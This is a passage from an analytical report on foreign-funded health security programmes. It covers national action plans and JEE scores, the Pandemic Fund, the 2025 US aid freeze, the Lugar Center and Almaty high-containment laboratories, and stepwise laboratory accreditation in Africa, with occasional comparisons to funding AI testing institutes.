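The government and its donors had therefore agreed to pay for 62% of the activities but only 37% of the cost. An unfunded activity cost about four times as much as a funded one, which suggests that funders preferred cheap items and left expensive investments for later. The $107.8 million had only been approved or committed, so less may have arrived. Funders could easily treat a plan for AI testing the same way, since a training workshop costs much less than several years of evaluators' salaries.

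By August 2024, officials had completed 39 of the 166 activities, 105 were in progress and 22 had not started. Progress was highest in risk communication, medical supplies and reporting, at 85% each, while biosafety and biosecurity reached 29%. The people responsible for the work agreed on these ratings among themselves, with evidence for each one, so the true figures are unlikely to be much better.

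External reviewers returned in 2023 and gave Sierra Leone 46%. Fofanah and colleagues list how many indicators stood at each level in both reviews. These counts give an average of about 2.3 out of 5 in both 2016 and 2023, despite seven years of planning. The stricter tool may hide some real progress, and the country's scores in its compulsory self-reports to WHO rose from 38% in 2018 to 55% in 2024. But the reviewers' 46% was lower than the 51% that officials had given the country two years earlier using the same edition of the tool.

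*Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* reports that Uganda's score rose from 50% in 2017 to 60% in 2021. This reported improvement has a similar weakness, because the first score came from a JEE and the second from Uganda's own officials.

### Whether supported countries improved more than others

A fair test would compare funded countries with similar countries that received nothing, but the way the US chose its partners makes this difficult. *Putting America First by Stopping Outbreaks at Their Source*, an article from the American Foreign Service Association, explains that officials considered each country's health system, social and economic conditions, and travel and trade links with the United States. Choosing weak countries could exaggerate the benefit of aid, because they have more room to improve, or hide it, because they face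 more obstacles. Choosing countries with cooperative governments would probably exaggerate the benefit.

GAO compared scores from 2016 and 2017 with scores from late 2019 in the 17 countries of the first group. Of 463 scores, 195 had risen, 230 had stayed the same and 38 had fallen. Scores for antimicrobial resistance improved most often, with 35 of 62 rising. For biosafety and biosecurity, 12 of 31 scores rose and three fell. GAO had no comparison group, so it could not tell how many scores would have risen anyway.

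The two sets of scores also came from different people. Nearly all the early scores came from JEEs. US officials in each country gave the later ones, and only for indicators on which the US was running a programme, so they were in effect assessing their own work. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, CDC staff tended to give practical COVID-19 tasks lower scores than those in the JEE, so US officials may have scored plans and procedures in 2019 more generously than performance a year later.

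The U.S. Government (2024) set a clearer target, which was for each partner to reach level 4 in at least five technical areas. Of 25 countries with two or more years of support, five met the target, five came close and 15 missed it. Average scores rose in nine of 12 areas between 2018 and 2023, including emergency management (from 2.4 to 3.2) and biosafety and biosecurity (from 1.9 to 2.4). The average laboratory score fell from 3.4 to 3.2, at least partly because WHO had changed the questions. These figures are good evidence that many partners were still far from the target. The evidence that American money caused the gains is weak, because governments reported their own scores and the US gave no figures for countries it had not supported.

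Counts of activities are weaker evidence still. In *Contributions of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, Fitzmaurice, Mahar and colleagues (2017) report that the CDC helped the first 17 countries achieve 675 major accomplishments in two years. All the authors worked for the CDC, and their total does not include what unfunded neighbours achieved over the same period.

*Financial Assistance for Health Security* (Boyce, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of money. It tests whether, among 59 countries with a JEE, those that had received more foreign aid for a capacity scored higher on it. It analyses aid from the year of the assessment, the year before and two years before separately, and adjusts for population, national income, region and the year of assessment. It excludes high-income countries, countries at war and the three countries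 at the centre of the Ebola epidemic, including Sierra Leone.

Aid was associated with better scores in the same year for diseases that pass from animals to people, and one year later for legislation, laboratories, workforce and risk communication. Two years later, it was associated with worse scores for laboratories and emergency response. The study found no measurable effect on surveillance, biosafety, coordination or the overall score, though the biosafety estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Because the study estimated 39 separate effects, a couple of the seven that stood out could be due to chance.

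Boyce and colleagues could not fully correct for how donors choose countries. They argue that donors give more where they expect poor results, which would make aid look less useful than it is. That is plausible, but donors that prefer well-run ministries would make aid look more useful than it is. They also had no data on governments' own spending, and changes in the assessment tools prevented them from tracking each country's score over time. The study therefore gives some reason to think that money helps with particular capacities, but no good evidence that it raises overall preparedness.

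### The Pandemic Fund and co-investment

Since COVID-19, much of the new money for preparedness has come through the Pandemic Fund, based at the World Bank. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that it awarded $1.4 billion in three rounds, for 67 projects in 128 countries. Applicants asked for more than six times what was available. The grants equal little more than 1% of the lowest estimate of what the world needs over five years, so the Fund depends on attracting other money.

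Grants go through 14 approved organisations, such as UNICEF and the development banks, which must add money of their own or from other partners (Pandemic Fund, 2025). The Fund only encourages governments to add domestic money "where possible". By the Fund's count, the three rounds attracted $4.0 billion from governments and $6.1 billion from international partners, or about seven dollars for every dollar in grants.

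The ratio is less impressive than it looks because it counts commitments, which may cover only the cheaper work, as in Sierra Leone's plan. It also doesn't show that the grants caused the other spending, because a ministry can count money it had already budgeted and a bank can count a loan it would have made anyway. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calls additionality (whether the grants bring in money that would not otherwise have come) crucial. It also urged the Fund to build evaluation into projects from the start, in a comment on an evaluation by the World Bank's own evaluators.

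A co-investment rule can favour richer applicants, but poorer countries also win grants. In its third round, the Pandemic Fund (2026) awarded Malawi $25 million, the same as Mexico, and South Sudan $21.6 million, slightly less than Türkiye. In 2026 the Fund opened a separate round for high-risk countries it had not yet supported, setting sums aside in advance and giving them a year to apply. This suggests that open competition had not reached the weakest states.

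The Fund also reports results, including 353 laboratories set up or improved and 2,402 field epidemiologists trained. These outputs are useful, but they are weak evidence of how well a country would handle an outbreak. Nearly half of the countries supported in the first two rounds report that they matched their projects to gaps in their national action plans. The rest either did not link funding to assessment or did not report doing so.

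### What the withdrawal of 2025 did

In January 2025, the Trump administration ordered a review of foreign aid and then froze payments, even for work already under way. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), which the health policy group updated in August 2026, gives the clearest account of the damage:

- Organisations that ran US programmes let staff go.
- Money stopped for carrying samples to laboratories and for the phone plans of contact tracers, who look for people exposed to an infection.
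- At USAID, the number of staff supporting outbreak responses abroad fell from about 50 to six within weeks.
- An exemption for life-saving work covered some outbreak response, but organisations struggled to get permission to restart and then to get paid.

The administration dissolved USAID and moved its remaining health programmes to the State Department in July 2025. In January 2026 it completed the US withdrawal from WHO. The withdrawal may weaken assessment as well as response, because WHO had been the main funder of Sierra Leone's annual self-assessments and quarterly reviews.

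Funding recovered more than staffing did. Congress provided $1.1 billion for bilateral health security work in 2026, compared with $1.25 billion in 2024, although such funds do not always reach programmes. The CDC kept working abroad and reports that it supported more than 210 outbreak investigations in 75 countries in 2025.

Britain announced in 2025 that it would end the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and surveillance of drug-resistant infections in Africa and Asia. The effect on individual laboratories is harder to establish than that of the American freeze. But the closure removed support from the area where GAO had found the most frequent gains, and where few countries had got beyond level 3.

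Most of this evidence concerns money and staff. It does not measure how many tests laboratories stopped running or how much longer outbreaks went unnoticed. The most alarming figure, more than 28,000 extra cases a year of dangerous diseases such as Ebola and Marburg, is a forecast from an internal USAID memo written while the agency was being closed.

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which became public in May 2026, was a more direct test. KFF found that once the US government knew about the outbreak, it responded about as fast as in the two previous outbreaks and initially gave more money. This is evidence against the strongest claims of collapse, but it doesn't show how long the virus had been spreading before a local laboratory identified it.

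The money for the response still came mostly from outside. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, a paper on a disease caused by one species of Ebola virus, describes a continental plan of about $518 million, of which African governments had pledged roughly 10%. The plan included $79 million to prepare other countries at high risk. National action plans were supposed to arrange that kind of spending before an outbreak.

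The US has since begun to replace its old programmes with multi-year bilateral health agreements. Under a strategy published in September 2025, most countries should be fully self-reliant by the end of their agreement. Every agreement signed so far covers health security, and the strategy's goal is for countries to detect dangerous outbreaks within seven days. *Goals and Gaps*, by the campaign group ONE, which supports the aim of greater efficiency, warns that some of the strategy's assumptions could leave gaps. The agreements are too new to show whether governments will take over the salaries and supplies that the US used to pay for.

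### Dependency and working systems

Some researchers argue that the withdrawal exposed an existing weakness. *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* (2026) points out that members of the East African Community still rely heavily on donors, and calls on these countries to budget for surveillance posts, district laboratories and stocks of protective equipment. JEE scores had shown the same problem for years. Of the 463 scores that GAO examined for 2019, 225 were at level 3, which means that a capacity exists without secure funding. In 2023 only two of the 25 countries in the American analysis had reached level 4 for financing. On this view, donors knew that the systems would struggle without them but kept paying, which made it easier for finance ministries not to fund the systems themselves.

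Others reply that the systems worked and that the US broke them. An article in the Foreign Service Journal (2025), a magazine for diplomats, argued that the American approach was succeeding and that these systems would fail in the next pandemic without continued investment. The magazine's readers include people who ran the programmes, but the details of the freeze support part of the case. Carrying samples to a laboratory is useful work regardless of who funds it, and even a committed health ministry could not have taken over hundreds of foreign contracts in a few days.

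The evidence fits both arguments. Governments had little domestic money ready to replace the aid because they had depended on it, and the freeze came so quickly that services stopped before anyone could look for a replacement. A planned handover over several years might have avoided much of the disruption, though governments would still have had to find the money. An AI testing unit that ran on a donor's cloud account would be even more exposed than a laboratory, which keeps its building and equipment when the payments stop.

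## High-containment laboratories built with foreign money

A laboratory for dangerous pathogens is safe only while somebody maintains its building and equipment. The US Department of Defense paid for some of the most expensive of these laboratories, in countries that had inherited Soviet collections of plague, anthrax and other pathogens. It did so through its Biological Threat Reduction Program, part of Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began in 1991 to secure weapons of mass destruction left by the Soviet Union. Two of the programme's laboratories, one in Georgia and one in Kazakhstan, have belonged to their national governments for several years.

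### What a level 3 laboratory needs

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and plague.

The main protection is air pressure. Fans draw more air out of the laboratory than they let in, so air flows only inward, from the corridor through an airlock into the room. The outgoing air passes through a HEPA filter, which traps at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the hardest size to catch. Staff handle live cultures in a biosafety cabinet, a partly enclosed workbench with its own fan and filters. Floors and walls have sealed joints so that staff can disinfect the whole room, and a steam steriliser kills any microbes in the waste.

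All of this depends on equipment and people outside the room. If the electricity fails, the fans and the inward airflow stop, so the laboratory needs generators and fuel. Filters clog and seals crack, so a specialist has to test the cabinets and ventilation, usually once a year, and certify that they still work. A country without such a specialist has to fly one in. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, joined an international visit to the Georgian laboratory. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) lists generators, boilers, fuel and water tanks, a diesel pumping station and an incinerator among the things the visitors saw.

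### The Lugar Center in Georgia

The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research began work in 2013 on the edge of Tbilisi. The US government spent $150 million building it, according to U.S. Army Medical Research Directorate-Georgia's *Lugar Center supports Georgian NCDC on COVID-19 response* (2020). The centre diagnoses dangerous infections, supports Georgia's public-health programmes and holds the national collection of pathogens in one secure place. In February 2018 that collection included 945 strains of the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, brucellosis and botulism. Bringing such stocks together helps raise a country's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) score.

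Georgia took over in stages. DFWatch reports that the government dissolved the centre as a separate legal body and gave its property to the National Center for Disease Control (NCDC). The US embassy dates the full handover, which included a network of 20 laboratories, to 2015. In JAMnews' *Talk of stopping projects*, the NCDC's former head, Amiran Gamkrelidze, said Georgia has paid for maintenance only since 2018. Georgia therefore seems to have owned the laboratories for about three years before it started paying to maintain them.

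*NCDC / Lugar Center Capacities and Current Activities* (Imnadze, 2018), a presentation by the NCDC's deputy head, gives the centre's 2017 budget, which is a rough indication of that bill.

| Item | Lari (million) | US dollars (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1.61 | 0.65 |
| Operating costs | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Security | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Laboratory supplies | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Research and other projects | 5.64 | 2.25 |
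| Total | 9.48 | 3.79 |

The dollar figure for projects in the table is converted from lari at the rate Imnadze uses for the other items, because the $2.70 million in the presentation is inconsistent with the total.

Without projects, the centre cost about $1.5 million a year to run, or 1% of what it cost to build. With projects, the share was 2.5%. The 1% figure is probably too low for planning elsewhere. Salaries averaged only about $8,600 a year if the budget's salary line covers all 75 employees. The budget also shows no separate provision for replacing the building or its equipment. If these last 30 years on average, replacing them at the original price would cost $5 million a year, more than three times the basic budget. A government that budgeted only for running costs could therefore be unable to afford a new ventilation system when the old one wears out.

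Security and maintenance also take a lot of people. Besides its own 61 scientists, the centre relied on 33 police guards and on an outside company that provided 21 staff, including 14 engineers, to maintain the building.

The American design gave Georgia more high-containment space than it could use. An animal laboratory intended for level 3 failed certification because of its floor joints, wall coverings, containment seals and cage-washing area. Staff now prepare field samples there. The centre does ordinary level 2 work in other rooms designed for level 3, and Imnadze expected no need for more level 3 space in the near future. The working level 3 suite handled about 550 to 750 diagnostic tests a year, which is two or three per working day. A country may want spare capacity for an outbreak, but the failed animal laboratory could not provide it without further building work.

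During COVID-19, the US Army researchers based at the centre worked with the NCDC on diagnosis, and JAMnews reports that experts saw the centre as a key factor in Georgia's success against the virus. Nobody has shown how Georgia would have fared without the centre. Routine COVID-19 tests do not require level 3 containment, so the response probably relied more on the centre's trained staff and ordinary laboratories than on its most expensive rooms.

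The centre's funding for research is less secure than its funding for upkeep. Projects made up 59% of the 2017 budget, and foreign donors paid for many of them. When the US suspended aid to Georgia over what it considered anti-democratic policies, some of the centre's projects lost their funding. The health minister put the loss at no more than 2 million lari, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi, and the laboratory stayed open.

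In late August 2026, the acting US ambassador visited the centre and met American staff who still work with it. Geotimes' *აშშ-ის ელჩის მოვალეობის შემსრულებელი ემი დიაზი ლუგარის ცენტრს ეწვია* (2026) quotes the embassy as saying that Georgia's health ministry runs the laboratory and that it plays an important part in detecting infectious disease. The embassy has an interest in praising an American project, but the centre was clearly still operating 13 years after it opened.

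### The Central Reference Laboratory in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's laboratory in Almaty replaced an unsafe one. The country used to monitor plague and similar diseases through a Soviet network of institutes that fell into disrepair after 1991. Weber and Pilch (2020) report in *Kazakhstan's New National Laboratory is a Regional Resource for a Global Cause* that the central institute did work requiring level 2 and level 3 containment, but had none of the necessary controls when American involvement began. Weber had been the Pentagon official responsible for biological defence programmes, so he is partly defending his own work. Still, moving such work out of an unsafe building is a more convincing reason for a new laboratory than a general wish to improve capacity.

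Sources disagree about the funding and the opening date. NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* reports that $103 million was set aside for construction, while the Times of Central Asia puts American support at about $130 million. Reported opening dates range from 2016 to January 2020, perhaps because some accounts use the date work first began in the building and others use its formal opening.

The handover was quicker than in Georgia. Under the agreement, Kazakhstan took on ownership and all running costs as soon as construction ended. Ortcom.kz reports that the health, agriculture and science ministries all have scientists there. This gives more than one ministry a reason to defend the laboratory's budget. In May 2020 the laboratory was providing the country's COVID-19 testing capability. By March 2022 it had no American projects, according to the foreign minister in Interfax's *U.S. has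 no projects at Almaty biological laboratory* (2022). El.kz describes the laboratory's research as fully funded from the national budget.

Both countries have therefore kept their laboratories running, which shows that a handover can work where the government has money and wants the laboratory. The World Bank classes both as upper-middle-income countries, and Kazakhstan has oil revenue. A much poorer state would find it harder to pay even the Lugar Center's basic budget.

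### African laboratories after the funders left

Research studies paid to build a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda, and their funders supported it for one more year after the studies ended. *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory* reports that the university then paid the operating costs and the salaries of its permanent staff, but the laboratory struggled to service its ventilation and key equipment and to pay everyone else.

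The laboratory recovered by selling its services. Its managers worked out the cost of each test from the materials and staff time it needed, then charged fees that helped pay for salaries and repairs. Good reports from international auditors helped attract new research groups. The resulting income did not depend on a single donor, though it still depended mostly on foreign research. Fees suit a laboratory with regular customers better than one that exists mainly for rare emergencies.

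Nigeria bought a ready-made level 3 laboratory in a shipping container because no local company had the expertise to build or maintain one to international standards. Backup power, water tanks and other additions made it more expensive than a similar unit in Zambia. *Diagnostic system strengthening for drug resistant tuberculosis in Nigeria* reports that the Nigerian laboratory operated for five years without interruption. The extra spending on power and water was probably worthwhile, since a cheaper laboratory that shut down during power cuts would have been of little use to tuberculosis patients.

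Many ordinary laboratories have not done as well. Participants at an African workshop in August 2025 reported that equipment stood idle because of late spare parts, unreliable electricity and unaffordable service contracts. *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks*, which records the discussion, adds that donor funding rarely covers maintenance. African researchers interviewed for *Equity in international health research collaborations in Africa* described equipment that went unused once a project ended. Sierra Leone had received a great deal of foreign help because of Ebola, but laboratory workers there told researchers in 2019 that rain came through the roof onto the machines, according to *Invisible and undervalued*. None of these accounts measures how common the problem is, but they agree closely on its causes.

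A level 3 suite added to such a system becomes its most demanding equipment and relies on the same unreliable electricity supply. Donors would often do more good by first paying for several years of repairs to existing laboratories.

### Matching containment to the work

WHO has changed its advice in a way that favours smaller laboratories. Earlier practice tended to put each pathogen in a risk group and assign that group to a laboratory level. Under the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, staff instead consider what they will do with the pathogen, how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be. Most work only has to meet a set of core requirements. Riskier work needs "heightened control measures" chosen for the particular risk, and a very small amount needs maximum containment.

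Growing large quantities of live, drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria can release infectious droplets, so it requires strong protection. A rapid genetic test for the same bacteria, run on a sample treated to kill most of them, is much less dangerous. A country that needs only the rapid test may not need a level 3 suite.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly argues that biosafety measures which work in one country may not fit another's practices or resources. The unused level 3 rooms in Tbilisi support this view. But the new approach depends on local people who can judge risk well. Compliance with a fixed rule is easier to inspect, and a manager who is short of money might be too quick to conclude that a procedure is safe.

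Training is therefore as important as construction. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, has set up a regional programme to train and certify biosafety professionals in specialties that include managing biological risks and maintaining safety cabinets. Regional certification makes sense because a small country may have too few cabinets to keep a full-time specialist busy, but several neighbours could share a specialist. The 2025 workshop similarly proposed regional servicing hubs and mobile maintenance teams for repairs. Its participants were still describing basic maintenance problems, so there is little sign that the region has enough qualified people yet.

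No international body checks the results. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 biosafety level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. It finds no complete registry and no binding international oversight. The meaning of certification therefore varies by country.

### What the National Academies concluded

The main review of the American programme is *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The review covers about 20 years of the programme's work and concludes that trust between individual scientists and officials forms the "resilient core" of cooperation between institutions. The National Academies recommended that the programme choose staff for their diplomatic skills as well as their technical knowledge and that it "listen more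 than it directs". They also advised it to establish why it should work in a country before starting, and not to take on a partner just because it could.

This advice fits what happened in Georgia. The building might have been smaller if its planners had looked more closely at how many samples Georgian scientists expected to handle.

The review also found that it is difficult to measure how much such programmes reduce biological threats, and that common quantitative measures are ineffective. It suggested judging projects against written descriptions of success. Nobody can count the thefts or accidents that a secure laboratory prevented, so the US has no good answer to whether the Lugar Center was worth $150 million. Some simpler results are still easy to check, such as whether ventilation passes its annual test and whether the host government pays for repairs.

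### The weapons accusations

For years, Russian officials and media have accused these laboratories of secret military work. Documentaries blamed the Lugar Center for spreading dangerous viruses in Georgia, and in 2022 a spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry alleged that the center was studying insects as carriers of dangerous diseases. In Kazakhstan, even before the Almaty laboratory opened, observers suggested that the Pentagon might develop weapons there. The director of the institute that the laboratory was to replace denied this in Tengrinews' *Pentagon not developing biological weapons in Kazakhstan*.

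The evidence offered for such claims was often weak. China Daily (2023) repeated a report by TASS, a Russian state news agency, about social media posts that described people in protective suits near the Almaty laboratory after a supposed leak.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since the 1970s, has no inspectors to settle these disputes, so Georgia invited the treaty's members to see the Lugar Center. On 14 and 15 November 2018, representatives of 17 countries toured the site with three other participants, including Lentzos. Russia did not take part, though at least one Russian television channel filmed the opening briefing. The visitors saw all the laboratories, the US Army unit's rooms, the generators and the roof. They asked for documents and questioned staff. Four of them spent three hours discussing and observing work in the level 3 suite.

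Their joint report concluded that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". Lentzos called the visit exemplary but stressed that it was not an inspection. The visitors made no formal judgement on whether Georgia was complying with the treaty, and the hosts could restrict access case by case. Georgia had announced the visit nearly four months in advance. The treaty's members discussed the results that December, and Russia and China were among those who commented. The issues included the lack of a robust method and whether visitors should take samples.

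These criticisms of the method are fair, and they apply to any announced visit. Weber and Pilch acknowledge that the same equipment and skills can serve peaceful research or weapons work. A two-day visit to Tbilisi could not rule out a hidden programme. It did provide much better evidence than the accusers had offered, because the visitors could compare the staff, equipment and pathogen records with what Georgia had declared.

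The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revived the dispute in June 2026. She said in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) that the US had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, that officials had hidden this from Americans, and that some of the research was dangerous and had very little oversight. The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* replied that the laboratories were never secret, since the State Department had publicly described the programme in Ukraine in 2020. The Belarusian Investigative Center's fact-check, *Swine fever, not bioweapons*, found that the released documents did not support claims of weapons development. Russia's foreign ministry nevertheless said the announcement confirmed its earlier claims.

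Gabbard's complaint about weak oversight should be considered separately from the weapons claim. With no complete registry or binding international rules, outsiders have good reason to ask how safely any high-containment laboratory operates, including those in the United States.

### How military funding affected trust

Military funding made the accusations easier to believe. The Pentagon had paid for both buildings, and nine American military personnel worked at the Lugar Center in 2018. The army unit did ordinary medical research, such as finding the causes of fevers and diarrhoea, and told the visitors that none of its work was classified. But Georgian officials could not deny that a foreign army had a laboratory there. An AI testing institute that took money from a foreign defence ministry would probably face similar suspicion, particularly if the donor's staff worked there.

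Kazakhstan kept the building and ended American involvement, which let its foreign minister give a simpler answer in 2022. Rumours about the country's pathogen research continued. In autumn 2026, after a fire at Almaty's centre for especially dangerous infections, officials denied that the fire was connected to rumours of plague in Russia and said it had not damaged the laboratories, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *В Казахстане опровергли связь пожара в Алматы со слухами о чуме*.

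Civilian funding would not necessarily have protected Georgia either. JAMnews reports that Russian disinformation also targeted the country's programme to eliminate hepatitis C. The hostility between the two governments therefore explains part of the distrust.

Military budgets can also last longer than aid budgets. In February 2026, after the cuts to American health aid, the Pentagon agency behind both laboratories gave the research organisation Battelle a new contract for biological threat reduction, worth up to $93.3 million (Battelle, 2026). A health ministry may reasonably accept such money if the alternative is an unsafe laboratory, but it should expect to spend time defending the choice.

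On 10 September 2026, Kazakhstan opened a virology laboratory in the city of Turkistan as part of a project supported by the multilateral Pandemic Fund, with help from WHO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), according to UNDP's *Modern virology laboratory supported by the Pandemic Fund opens in Turkistan* (2026). No single foreign government controls that money, so the laboratory should be harder to portray as an American military site. It will still need money for filters, spare parts and salaries after the project ends.

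## Stepwise accreditation of medical laboratories in Africa

Most medical tests are done in ordinary hospital laboratories, which need reliable routines more than high-containment rooms. ISO 15189, the international standard for these routines, covers matters such as staff, equipment, records and the correction of mistakes. A laboratory gains accreditation when an authorised outside body inspects it and confirms that it meets the standard.

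Accreditation is all or nothing, so a manager who took a laboratory from meeting a third of the requirements to meeting two-thirds would have received no recognition for it. Most public laboratories in Africa were so far from the standard that they had little reason to start. *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement in quality* (Yao and Luman, 2014) cites a May 2013 survey that found only two accredited government laboratories in the 48 countries of sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa. According to ASLM's *Strengthening laboratory quality systems across Africa*, people often thought accreditation was complex, costly and unattainable.

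In 2009 WHO's African office, the CDC and other partners launched a graded alternative, which they later named the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA). The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM) runs it. Its companion training programme, Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), began the same year. The US government's AIDS programme has paid for most of the training.

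### Points and stars

SLIPTA auditors visit a laboratory and score it out of 275 points on a 12-section checklist. The percentage score determines how many stars the laboratory receives, and the stars are valid for two years. *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)* (Datema, Oskam and colleagues, 2020) gives the ratings of the 314 laboratories that ASLM had audited by April 2019.

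| Stars | Score (%) | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 55 | 37 |
| 1 | 55–64 | 73 |
| 2 | 65–74 | 101 |
| 3 | 75–84 | 75 |
| 4 | 85–94 | 25 |
| 5 | 95 or more | 3 |

Laboratories can collect points in any order, so the stars give little guidance on what to do first. Datema and colleagues point out that in the 2015 checklist, writing 36 standard procedures earned five points, while three much easier tasks, such as listing the laboratory's documents, earned six. About 45% of the points were for buildings, staff, equipment and supplies, and only 22% were for finding and correcting faults. That checklist fully covered just 35% of the clauses in ISO 15189, so even a five-star laboratory could have a lot left to do to meet the standard. ASLM's *SLIPTA Checklist V3* (2023) follows the 2022 edition of the standard.

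The entry rules also work against the scheme's purpose. To enter, a laboratory needs a health ministry to select it and must already score at least 55% on its own audit. Laboratories starting SLMTA, a training programme that uses the same checklist, scored 39% on average. In practice, weaker laboratories could still join the training and earn official stars later.

### Workshops, projects and mentoring

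SLMTA starts with a baseline audit. Managers and quality officers then attend three workshops, and after each one they carry out improvement projects in their laboratories. Supervisors visit to check progress. Many programmes also provide mentors, experienced specialists who work alongside the staff for days or weeks at a time. A final audit with the same checklist measures the change.

The workshops in Tanzania lasted five days each and were three months apart, according to *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* (Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues, 2026). They were in English, so supervisors then went over the material in Kiswahili. The projects are often simple. One laboratory in Botswana cut its annual losses on expired chemicals from $18,000 to $40, according to *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* (Luman, Yao and Nkengasong, 2014).

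### Mbagathi Hospital, from zero stars to accreditation

The laboratory at Mbagathi Hospital in Nairobi serves about 20,000 patients a month. It joined SLIPTA in 2011 and reached two stars, but its managers showed little commitment and its supporting organisation withdrew. *Establishing a sustainable quality management system in a public clinical laboratory* (Okonji, Maitima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory had no stars when a new programme began in March 2021. Mentors from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, a CDC-funded American organisation, then spent one or two weeks there every two months.

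| Section | Maximum | First audit | Midterm | Last audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | 28 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| Management review | 14 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Organisation and personnel | 22 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Client management | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Equipment | 35 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Evaluation and audits | 15 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Purchasing and inventory | 24 | 17 | 15 | 24 |
| Process control | 32 | 19 | 29 | 32 |
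| Information management | 21 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Faults and corrective action | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Incident management | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Facilities and biosafety | 43 | 28 | 33 | 41 |
| Reported total | 275 | 127 | 224 | 260 |
| Stars | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The sections of the first audit add up to 124 rather than 127, but either total means zero stars.

Some of the largest gains came from work that needed little equipment. The laboratory's scores for auditing itself and for tracing and correcting faults rose from zero to full marks. Staff raised the number of written technical procedures from 10 to 63. Section heads took responsibility for quality, so the work continued when the manager was away. The hospital also repaired leaking sinks and broken windows and bought fire extinguishers.

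Funding also mattered. Before 2021 the laboratory had no substantial budget and sometimes worked with chemicals on loan from its supplier. The hospital informally agreed to reinvest the laboratory's fees in it if its service and income improved. The laboratory's budget reached 16 million shillings ($125,000) in 2022 and 30 million in 2023, while the number of tests rose from 113,400 in 2021 to 446,428 in 2023.

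The laboratory gained ISO 15189 accreditation in December 2022. Okonji and colleagues count 15 months of mentoring before this, although 21 months had passed since the first audit. The mentors, laboratory staff and CDC officials helped write the paper, so the accreditation, which an outside body granted, is better evidence than the scores. Mentoring was not the only cause of the laboratory's progress, since the programme also supplied new equipment for COVID-19 testing.

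### Results across countries

By the end of 2013, SLMTA had enrolled 617 laboratories in 47 countries, 23 of them in Africa. Yao and Luman examined the 302 laboratories that had completed the programme. These laboratories' average score rose from 39% to 64% in about 16 months, and the share with no stars fell from 85% to 30%. Just over a fifth gained three stars or more. By September 2014, six SLMTA laboratories had gained accreditation, four of them under ISO 15189.

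The number of accredited medical laboratories in Africa rose from 382 in 2013 to 668 in 2020, but only 113 of these had registered for SLIPTA and 178 had enrolled in SLMTA. Most of the accredited laboratories were in South Africa and Kenya, which have their own accreditation bodies. ASLM had hoped to enrol 2,500 laboratories by 2020. It counts 674 in 28 countries with SLIPTA certification by 2024.

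Tanzania has some of the best recent results. By 2018, only three of its SLMTA laboratories were accredited. Officials found that year that staff struggled to audit their own work, find and correct the causes of faults, and check new test methods. The officials added three weeks of intensive training on these tasks, supplied template documents and began asking hospitals to apply instead of choosing them. By 2023, 50 of the 138 laboratories were accredited.

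Torokaa and colleagues credit the new approach, but the old one may have contributed to some of the later successes, because the pilot enrolled laboratories that had already been through it. Accreditation also reached the larger hospitals first, covering 24 of 28 regional referral hospitals but only 15 of 81 district hospitals. An accredited laboratory may have met the standard for only some of its tests, most often rapid blood tests for infections such as HIV.

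Ghana's results are probably closer to what an ordinary laboratory would achieve. *Implementing laboratory quality management systems in Ghana* (Kploanyi, Dowdy and colleagues, 2026) reports audits of 45 randomly selected health facilities and all four public-health laboratories, conducted with a shortened checklist between 2021 and 2023. The median score was 50%, below one star. Ghana had more than 800 clinical laboratories, but only five public laboratories had ISO 15189 accreditation. The country had adopted SLMTA in 2009 but enrolled only 15 laboratories in its first three groups.

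### What it costs

Published costs vary widely because they cover different parts of the programme. Luman and colleagues collected these figures:

| Country | What the figure covers | Cost per laboratory ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Workshops, supervision and audits | 5,800–5,900 |
| Zimbabwe | Mentoring and supervision | 5,700–9,600 |
| Cameroon | Workshops only | 21,100–21,500 |
| Ghana | Workshops, mentoring and improvement projects | 40,000 |
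| Kenya | Projects and fees to reach ISO 15189 after SLMTA | 36,500 |

Most of these figures leave out local salaries, and nobody had costed the whole programme. Even so, the programme is cheap compared with other laboratory aid. At Ghana's cost per laboratory, the $150 million that the US spent on the Lugar Center would have covered 3,750 laboratories.

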